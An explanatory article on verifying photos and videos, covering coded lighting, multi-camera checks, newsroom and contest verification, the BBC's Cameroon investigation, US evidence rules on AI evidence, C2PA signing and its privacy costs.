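The additions so far depend on the camera. *Noise-Coded Illumination* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra signal in the lamps instead, by varying their brightness slightly in a secret random pattern. Any camera in the room records the pattern without its owner doing anything, and someone who knows the pattern can later use it to look for edits.

For one pixel and one coded lamp, the brightness in a video frame at time t is

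y(t) = (l + c(t)) × r + n(t),

where l is the lamp's steady brightness, c(t) is the secret variation, r measures how much of the lamp's light reaches that pixel by way of the scene, and n(t) is noise. The analyst multiplies each frame by the code and adds up the results:

r ≈ sum of c(t) × y(t) ÷ sum of c(t)².

The code is random and averages zero, so the steady light, the noise and light from other lamps nearly cancel out. Suppose the coded variation at a pixel is only a fifth as strong as the noise. Michael and colleagues used a window of 450 frames for most experiments, or 15 seconds at 30 frames a second. Over that window, the coded variation becomes about 0.2 × √450 ≈ 4.2 times as strong as the remaining noise.

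Doing this for every pixel produces a "code image", which shows the room as if the coded lamp were the only light. An object pasted into the video usually appears black in the code image, because the lamp never shone on it, and it lacks the shadow a real object would cast. In one test, the researchers added a stuffed animal to a table in a conference-room video, and both signs revealed the edit.

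The same code also shows when each part of a video was recorded. The analyst matches each part of the video to the part of the code it contains and plots one against the other. An untouched video gives an unbroken diagonal line. A cut breaks the line, and the size of the jump shows how much time is missing. In a mock television interview, an editor replaced an answer with footage from a sound check, making a person worried about fake campaign videos seem to support them. The plot showed that the replacement footage was recorded before the questions.

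Michael and colleagues kept the variations between two and nine cycles a second, because video at 24 frames a second cannot capture anything faster than 12 and very slow changes might make a camera adjust its exposure. They also made the code weaker at the frequencies where people notice flicker most. An ordinary computer screen or television could produce the signal without new hardware, and so could an LED lamp costing less than $50 after the researchers modified its dimming circuit and added a small controller.

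Researchers tested the method in nine real settings, including a lecture hall and a public event where an audience of more than 100 people noticed nothing. Nine settings are enough to show that it works, but a newsroom would want error rates from hundreds of videos. Outdoors, the first attempt to match the whole picture to the code failed because of noise from sunlight, so the researchers had to rely on shaded areas. Fast movement, deep shadow and overexposed areas can also make the result inconclusive. Heavy compression damages the code images sooner than the timing, but the method worked well on video compressed by popular sites.

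A forger who knows about the code has a harder job than an ordinary one, because the fake has to look right in both the normal picture and the code image. But edits that change only how much light a surface reflects, without altering its shape, are especially difficult to catch because the code changes in proportion. Darkening parts of a white placard to alter its slogan could be such an edit.

This protects a prepared venue well. A parliament could install coded lamps and check any visitor's video, even one from an old phone that doesn't sign its recordings or a copy that lost its credentials on a social platform. It could also use the code to detect a two-year-old speech from that room presented as yesterday's.

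Coded lighting works the same way whether a speaker is sincere or acting. If two politicians rehearse a quarrel and perform it in the hall, the video will still pass the lighting check. The method certifies that the light in the video came from that room at that time, but not why people acted as they did. The venue's owner may also be the stager. A government press office could arrange the event and hold the codes, and its lamps would then make the footage more convincing. Michael and colleagues leave open who should control access to the codes.

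The electricity grid already provides a crude code of this kind. Mains current alternates about 50 or 60 times a second, depending on the country, but the exact rate drifts, and lamps flicker at twice that rate. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026) uses the flicker as evidence that a camera recorded a real scene. It treats a missing signal as inconclusive, and a short clip can't reliably show even which region's grid supplied the light. *Moiré Video Authentication* (2026) takes a similar one-sided approach, using striped patterns whose shifts as the camera moves can't be copied precisely by current video generators. A staged scene could pass both checks, because its lamps run on the same grid and a striped pattern would behave normally on a film set.

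### Other people's cameras

Recordings from several devices can be checked against one another by time and geometry. If three phones film the same explosion, lines drawn from their positions towards the flash should meet at one point. The delay between the flash and the bang should also match each phone's distance. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a phone 170 metres away should record the bang half a second after the flash, and one 510 metres away should record it after a second and a half. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier system, FOCUS, that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions and can group videos of one event even when people filmed it from very different positions.

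Other people's recordings of the same event help with all three gaps. A photograph of a television passed off as a real scene would have to agree with what everyone else in the street recorded. A false place or date would conflict with those recordings, and another camera may have caught what a misleading clip left out.

Staging is harder to expose with additional recordings. If twenty strangers film two actors fighting in a street, all twenty recordings will be authentic even though the fight is staged. They can still expose the staging if they capture something the stager didn't plan to show. One stranger may have started filming early enough to catch the actors discussing their moves, or may have followed them round the corner. A careful stager would prevent this by choosing an empty street or supplying the other cameras.

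An example with assumed numbers shows what extra cameras are worth if the stager can bring them. Suppose that each device has a separate 10 per cent chance of being under the stager's control. All three are then under control with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Now add a 5 per cent chance that one party controls every device, perhaps because the three people filming are friends. The probability becomes

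0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%.

| Number of devices | All controlled, separate chances only | All controlled, with a 5% chance of one controlling party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

If the chances of controlling each device are independent, every new device makes control of all of them ten times less likely, but a 5 per cent chance of a common controller keeps the probability from falling below 5 per cent however many devices are added. Going from three devices to five then lowers the probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point, whereas reducing the chance of a common controller from 5 to 1 per cent would lower the figure for three devices to about 1.1 per cent. Finding out whether the people filming knew each other is therefore more useful than collecting a dozen extra clips.

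Bennett faced the same problem with beacons, since a dishonest operator could leak the random numbers to an accomplice in advance. The remedy was to combine numbers from several separately run beacons so that the result stays unpredictable if even one operator is honest. Bennett also warned that honest operators might all buy random-number generators that the same manufacturer had secretly sabotaged, and cameras from one maker have a similar weakness.

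Privacy protections can make it harder to judge whether recordings are independent. Apple hides which phone took a reference image, so a viewer can't tell from the signatures whether three pictures of a fight came from three witnesses or from one person who walked around with one phone.

### What the additions cost

| Addition | Photographs of screens | Staged scenes | Misleading context | Main cost |
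|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footage before and after | Helps if the screen's edge comes into view | Catches hasty preparation | Can restore what a late start left out | Storage, and video of passers-by |
| Several angles | Strong against ordinary screens | Exposes sets that work from only one side | Shows more of the surroundings | More bystanders in view |
| Challenges | Stop many prepared recordings | Almost no help | Can limit the possible time | Effort, and danger in a crisis |
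| Sensor data | Motion can expose a mismatch | Almost no help | Good evidence of place and time | Data about the photographer |
| Coded light | Little direct help | No help with performances | Dates footage from one venue and reveals cuts | Installation, and control of the codes |
| Independent devices | Strong | Help if one saw something unplanned | Strong on place, time and omissions | Exposure of witnesses and bystanders |

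Video takes up by far the most storage. At an assumed 10 megabits a second, a minute of video is 75 megabytes, so recording a minute on each side of a photograph adds 150 megabytes to a file of perhaps 3 megabytes. Someone who took 20 photographs a day would save 3 gigabytes of extra video daily, or about 1.1 terabytes a year. Editors often discard most of their footage, and *FrameProv* (2020), which proposes a way to show viewers how editors have changed a video, questions whether verification is feasible if somebody has to store many times the length of the finished video.

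A phone could publish only the hashes, which take 32 bytes each, and delete the video after a few weeks. After that, nobody could check what the missing minutes contained. Motion data takes far less space than video. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) records 15 channels of it 50 times a second, which is about 3 kilobytes a second if each number takes four bytes. Coded lamps don't store any video, which is one reason Michael and colleagues prefer them to a permanent reference camera.

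Even small files can reveal private information. The selfie system can use its motion data to judge whether the person holding the phone is who they claim to be, so the same data that supports a video could help a government identify who filmed it. Gregory notes that anything a photographer erases from an ordinary picture remains in the Apple reference image. An extra minute of signed video would add more faces and number plates for the photographer to worry about. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) explains that Apple's capture signatures authenticate the raw pixels but don't encrypt them, so anyone who has legitimately decrypted the file can read everything in it. Coded light also threatens privacy, because whoever holds the codes could work out when an employee secretly filmed a meeting.

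Passers-by, unlike photographers, cannot choose whether to accept these risks. If every phone kept a minute before and after each picture, millions of people would routinely save video, often with sound, of strangers who were not the subject of any photograph. Bennett foresaw blackmail and harassment, and suggested encrypting recordings and dividing the key among the people in them, so that nobody could open a recording unless all of them agreed or a court overruled them. That could work for a telephone call between two people. For a room where people come and go, Bennett proposed detecting who was present with radio transponders like those used at motorway tolls. The same protection on a public street would require identifying every passer-by.

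## Who can vouch for what a recording means?

Extra sensors, coded lamps and second cameras let a machine sign more information, but none of them records why a car burned or how an officer came by a bag of drugs. A person has to explain that, and other people have to check it. Event claims and caption claims are therefore testimony, and their value depends on how the speaker knows and what the speaker would lose by making a false statement. Newsrooms, photography contests, investigators and courts had ways to obtain and test such testimony long before cameras could sign pictures.

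### Newsrooms and contests

The Reuters handbook forbids photographers to stage or re-enact news events, direct the people in them or move objects at the scene. The Associated Press lets photographers ask people to pose only for portraits, and requires them to disclose this in the caption. The agencies can enforce these rules because they know who took each picture. They can ask for the rest of the shoot, send a colleague to the same street and dismiss a photographer who lied.

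Editors have less information when a stranger posts a picture of a burning car. They usually begin by asking for the original file, the pictures taken just before and after, and details outside the frame, such as what stood across the street. Someone who copied the picture from another account usually can't answer, but someone who was there can, and the editor can check the answer against street-level images on a map service. An activist who staged the scene could also answer every question, so editors look for a second witness with no connection to the first.

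World Press Photo, the contest that withdrew Giovanni Troilo's prize over a picture whose stated location was wrong, defines staging in *What counts as manipulation* as arranging something "in order to mislead the audience". It uses a separate term, setting up, for directing people or asking them to repeat what they were doing before the photographer arrived. Re-enactments can be acceptable if they serve the story and the photographer explains them in the caption.

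Photographers who reached the later rounds of the 2026 contest had to send the file that their camera recorded, according to World Press Photo's *Verification process*. A single raw file was enough, but those who had only a JPEG or a phone picture had to send at least seven frames, with three from before the entry and three from after it. Anyone who did not send the required files was eliminated. Two analysts then independently compared each original with the entry. World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?* explains that they load the two pictures as layers in Photoshop, align them and switch between them to reveal any differences.

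The comparison tests integrity, and a signed editing history could save the analysts some of that work. They would still have to judge whether a darkened background hides something important, because the rules allow moderate changes to colour and contrast.

The contest checks for staging and false captions later, after the jury has chosen the winners. An outside research team checks whether the people named in a caption are in the picture, whether a news event took place, whether the place and date are right and whether the caption names the correct species of animal. Of these details, a signed time and place would help confirm the place and date. The contest reserves this research for winners, probably because it takes far longer than comparing two files.

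### One investigation, step by step

War crimes investigators often can't question the photographer because they don't know who it was. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, first published in 2020 by the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley, sets standards for such investigations. Investigators who follow it log how they found each item, save it with its web address and context, and compute a hash when they collect it, so that a court can check that nobody has changed it since. They then verify the source (who posted the item, and why), the content (by comparing it with maps, satellite pictures and weather records) and the file itself, where a C2PA record helps most.

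A BBC investigation from 2018 shows how much investigators can establish from content alone. That July, a video spread online in which soldiers lead two women and two young children along a dirt track, blindfold them and shoot them. Cameroon's government called the video fake. In September, the BBC's Africa Eye team published *Anatomy of a Killing*, which reconstructed the event in stages:

1. Place. A mountain ridge is visible at the start of the video. A source suggested the area around Zelevet, in the far north of Cameroon, and the team found a matching ridge line there. It then matched buildings, trees and tracks with satellite pictures.
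2. Year. One building in the video appeared in satellite pictures only until February 2016, so the killing happened earlier. The walls around another structure did not yet exist in November 2014, so it happened later.
3. Season. The video shows a footpath that appeared only in the hot, dry months from January to April.
4. Date. The soldiers' shadows gave a range from 20 March to 5 April 2015.
5. People. Reporters compared the uniforms and rifles with other pictures of Cameroonian soldiers in the area. They also matched a nickname spoken in the video to a Facebook profile, and a former soldier confirmed the man's identity.

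The satellite pictures supplied the same kind of lower and upper time bounds as Apple's two tokens, though they lay more than a year apart. The shadows narrowed the interval. On level ground, a person's height divided by the length of their shadow gives the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, a. The direction of the shadow on the map gives the sun's compass bearing, A. At latitude φ,

sin δ = sin φ × sin a + cos φ × cos a × cos A,

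where δ is the latitude at which the sun stands directly overhead that day. Zelevet lies at about 11 degrees north. If, to take invented measurements, the sun stood 45 degrees high on a bearing of 97 degrees, δ would be about 2.9 degrees north, which happens around 28 March and again around 15 September. The footpath would rule out September. An error of one degree in the bearing would move the March date by about two days, so investigators who work from shadows usually give a range.

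Cameroon's government had announced the arrest of seven soldiers by the time the BBC published. In September 2020, a military court sentenced four of them to ten years in prison and a fifth to two years.

If the phone had signed the time and place, the team could have skipped most of the first four stages, as long as the soldier who filmed had left location switched on. To identify the men, the team would still have needed pictures from elsewhere and a person who knew one of them. In the video, the soldiers accuse the women of belonging to the armed group Boko Haram, and no measurement of light or position could test that accusation.

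### What a US court decides

To use a photograph in a US federal court, a party must first authenticate it under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, by producing enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party says it is. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, describes this as a low standard. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the photograph authentic. The other side can still argue to the jury that the photograph is misleading.

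How much a camera's signature proves depends on what the party says the item is. If a prosecutor offers the picture of the burnt-out car as "a photograph taken with this camera on 3 March", the signature and a trusted time-stamp come close to proving that. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify the output of a reliable electronic system in writing, without appearing as a witness. If the prosecutor offers the same file as "a photograph of an attack", the signature adds almost nothing, and someone who knows about the attack has to testify. The Baltimore officer's video was likewise authentic as footage from his body camera but not as footage of him finding the drugs.

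The caption is a statement that somebody made outside court, so it is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that an attack happened, and the judge will normally exclude it unless an exception applies. American courts generally do not treat a time that a machine recorded by itself as hearsay, because no person stated it. C2PA similarly separates what a device recorded from what a person typed. But a court, unlike a validator, can have the person who wrote the caption answer questions under oath.

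### Draft rules on AI evidence

As of December 2026, none of the proposed federal rules on AI evidence was in force. The committee released a draft Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, covering acknowledged AI output, such as a facial recognition match, that a party offers without an expert witness. After mixed comments, the committee rewrote the draft so that the party would ordinarily need an expert and would have to notify the other side. At its 7 May 2026 meeting, it decided not to publish the new version yet.

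The committee also decided that deepfakes did not justify changing Rule 901 for now, because courts had rarely had to deal with them. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen reported a deepfake issue. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, puts the number of judges surveyed at nearly 1,000. The committee is keeping a working draft, Rule 901(c), in reserve. It has two steps:

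1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that it did.
2. If the party succeeds, the side offering the item must show that it is more likely than not authentic.

At the second step, a capture signature could be stronger evidence than a witness. The committee's explanatory note warns that someone who knows the scene "may well think that the item is genuine" when it is a deepfake. For a staged recording, the witness could be stronger evidence, because a signature is equally consistent with a staged scene and a real one, and the witness may be the only person who knows the difference. The draft rule wouldn't apply to staging or false captions, because it covers only items that generative AI fabricated.

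The first step protects people whose recordings carry no signature, because an opponent can't force an inquiry merely by saying "deepfake". The note also cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a federal court in New York set aside a judgment for the defendant after the defendant's lawyer told the jury, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is needed, as Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

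### When a person signs the caption

Early versions of the C2PA specification let software sign on behalf of a person or organisation, but since version 2.0 only hardware and software can sign a manifest, and only for themselves. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), has since designed an identity assertion, which lets a named person or publisher add their own signature inside the manifest.

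To use the letters from the beginning of the subject, let B be the assertion that binds the manifest to the picture, H the hash function and L the list that the device or program signs. Let C be an assertion that contains the caption. The identity assertion, I, then works like this:

- I contains H(B), H(C) and a role, such as "publisher".
- The named person or organisation signs these contents with its own key.
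- L contains H(I), along with H(B) and H(C).

H(C) no longer matches the entry the publisher signed if someone rewrites the caption, and H(B) no longer matches if someone moves the identity assertion to another picture. The publisher therefore can't plausibly deny signing this caption for this picture, unless somebody stole its key. But the signature covers only the assertions listed in I, so a publisher can vouch for a picture without vouching for the text beside it. The signature also doesn't cover a caption in a social media post.

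A viewer still has to know that the name belongs to the right organisation. The IPTC keeps a list of news publishers whose identity it has verified. When CBC/Radio-Canada joined, the IPTC quoted the broadcaster as saying audiences could confirm that content was "legitimately from Canada's national public broadcaster". This is a claim about identity, and a state propaganda channel could truthfully make the same kind of claim about itself.

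Publishers' signatures are good at exposing impersonation. In April 2022 a video with BBC logos blamed Ukraine for a missile attack on a railway station in the Donbas that killed 57 people. The BBC had not made it, but "the only thing we could do was tweet denials", Laura Ellis, its head of technology forecasting, told IBC. In Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology*, representatives of The Chanzo, a Tanzanian news site, described similar misuse of their brand and said that people recycled old video during crises. A signature would help with the recycled video only if its first publisher had signed it and the record had survived.

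France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening bulletins every day since September 2025, and according to IPTC it was the first news provider to sign its daily output routinely. *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA* (Rat, 2025) presents daily signing as a practical way to strengthen public trust in news seen online.

Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, launched a trial version for photographs in July 2026, with help from the BBC and its charity, BBC Media Action. The grant paid for two cameras that sign pictures. A certificate for CAWG's identity assertion names Suspilne as the publisher, and readers can open a "cr" mark on the website to see the record. Two cameras can't take all of a national broadcaster's pictures, and Suspilne also wants to cover its archive, which no signing camera recorded. For most of its pictures, the record will establish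 that Suspilne published them, and readers will depend on its editors for anything else they need to know about them. One of the project's developers said that users shouldn't need to understand cryptography to know "whether an image can be trusted", because algorithms "under editorial supervision" would do the work, but that promise depends mostly on the supervision.

A signature lets people trace a lie to whoever signed it, but it does not prevent the lie. Everyone knew who had made the anteater picture, the Charleroi series and the Baltimore video, yet all three were misleading. Knowing who was responsible later allowed the competitions to withdraw their prizes and a prosecutor to bring charges. *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem* (Footen, Silverman and Michael, 2026), a trade magazine article, similarly credits provenance with strengthening accountability but leaves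 people to decide what to believe.

### Accountability and the photographer's safety

Accountability requires someone to know who is vouching for a recording, and for some photographers that is dangerous. Apple objects that systems based on C2PA can tie a picture to a public identity, either a particular device or a person. Apple's own design hides even whether two reference images came from the same phone. Gregory credits Apple for not linking trust in an image to identity.

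This protects a witness well, but it leaves nobody accountable for the caption. If an anonymous photographer uses a reference image to pass off a staged beating as real, Apple has no false image to revoke, because the sensor recorded what was there. Viewers also can't look up the photographer's earlier work. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) proposes a system with similar privacy, in which a registry keeps only hashes of pictures and rounded times. The paper acknowledges that a staged scene from a registered camera passes verification and describes this limit as intentional.

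Signers can reveal part of their identity without giving their name, which makes them safer but less accountable. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, imagines a photographer who documents abuses and wants to show an affiliation with a news agency without revealing who they are. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, since a government could then force it to disclose the name. Cryptographic credentials can prove that a signer belongs to a group without revealing which member signed.

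| Who signs | Who can answer for a false caption | What a hostile government could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The photographer, by name | The photographer | Who took the picture |
| A publisher that knows the photographer | The publisher, which can question the photographer | The name, if it forces the publisher to hand it over |
| The photographer, under one lasting pseudonym | Nobody by name, though the pseudonym can lose its reputation | Which pictures one person took, and what they reveal together |
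| An unidentified member of a news agency | The agency, which can't tell whom to question | That somebody at the agency took it |
| Only the camera | Nobody | What kind of device took it, and roughly when |

A publisher can vouch for a photographer it knows while keeping the photographer's name out of the file, as newspapers have long done with confidential sources. The publisher's own reputation then backs the caption. But this depends on a publisher that can resist pressure, and someone filming a beating in an alley may have no publisher.

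WITNESS raised this conflict in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), which warned that people could use authenticity tools for surveillance and asked what happens if checkmarks "work too well". In July 2026 it launched a report with seven scenarios of abuse, including the disclosure of identities, profiling and surveillance, according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*. In scenarios described by the law firm Marks & Clerk, someone uses credentials to trace a documentary maker or a critic of a government, and a government keeps a person out of a job verifying content because of their views. The risk of such exclusion also applies to lists of verified publishers, because whoever controls a list can favour their friends. Jacobo Castellanos, who presented the report for WITNESS, nevertheless called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and asked for safeguards while the system is still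 taking shape.

C2PA anticipated much of this. Its assessment of potential harms (C2PA, 2024) describes governments that could force journalists to register their identities, or demand stored records to find dissidents. C2PA responds that its standard is opt-in and lets people remove sensitive information, but admits that these features can't stop a state from misusing the system, for instance through legislation.

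### What California will require

A California law will make signing, or something like it, the default on new recording devices. AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, amends the state's AI Transparency Act and adds requirements for makers of cameras, phones with cameras or microphones, and voice recorders. On any model they first produce for sale in the state from 1 January 2028, they must offer users the option of a hidden disclosure in each recording and embed it by default. The disclosure must include the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date of the recording. These requirements apply only as far as they are technically feasible and compatible with widely adopted standards.

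The law also applies after capture, but only to how the provenance record is handled. From 1 January 2027, social media platforms, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data that meets such standards, tell users when it reliably shows that a camera or an AI system produced the content, and let them inspect it. They may not knowingly remove it. These duties concern data about the device or system, which the law distinguishes from data that could identify a person.

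AB 853 does not require camera makers to measure depth, record a location, detect screens or check captions. It therefore supports the capture claim and the date in the caption claim, but not the scene or event claims. Its larger effect may be that more recordings reach viewers with a provenance record, since platforms would have to stop removing those records.

### Genuine footage without a signature

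C2PA calls the suspicion that could fall on unsigned media an "implied falsehood". Its 2024 assessment rates this danger high on all five of its scales (severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups). It gives the same ratings to a "two tier trust system", in which large media companies can sign and small ones can't, and to overconfidence in technical signals. These ratings are the judgements of a task force that consulted affected communities, not measurements.

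Some of the suspicion would be rational, as a calculation with assumed numbers shows. Suppose that a viewer gives an eyewitness video a 50 per cent chance of being genuine before checking for a signature, and that fakes never carry one. If 5 per cent of genuine videos arrive signed, a missing signature lowers the chance only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1) ≈ 49%.

If 80 per cent of them arrive signed, it falls to

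0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1) ≈ 17%.

But the 80 per cent is an average. In a town where people use old phones, or turn credentials off because they fear the police, perhaps 5 per cent of genuine videos would carry a signature. An unsigned video from that town would still have a 49 per cent chance of being genuine, and a viewer who applied the average would wrongly dismiss it. C2PA lists other reasons why honest people might have no credentials, such as pirated software that won't sign, and says viewers shouldn't dismiss their content.

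A missing signature can help expose impersonation for the same reason. If the BBC signed everything and 99 per cent of its clips reached viewers with the record intact, an unsigned clip with a BBC logo would have about a 1 per cent chance of being genuine on the same assumptions. A known publisher can raise the share of its clips that arrive with a record by signing consistently, though it needs platforms to keep the record. A stranger with a phone has no history of signing, so viewers can't draw the same conclusion when a signature is missing.

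Supporters can fairly reply that refusing to sign wouldn't help the stranger, because people already dismiss genuine footage as fake and a signature at least counters the claim that a computer made it. C2PA's harms documentation also describes the whole model as based on existing trust between viewer and signer.

The danger would grow if publishers and platforms relied on signatures instead of checking recordings. C2PA's assessment rates it unlikely that the technology will displace skilled fact-checkers. If that is wrong, the people most at risk would be those with evidence like the Cameroon video, which reached the BBC as an unsigned copy of unknown origin after a government had already called it fake.
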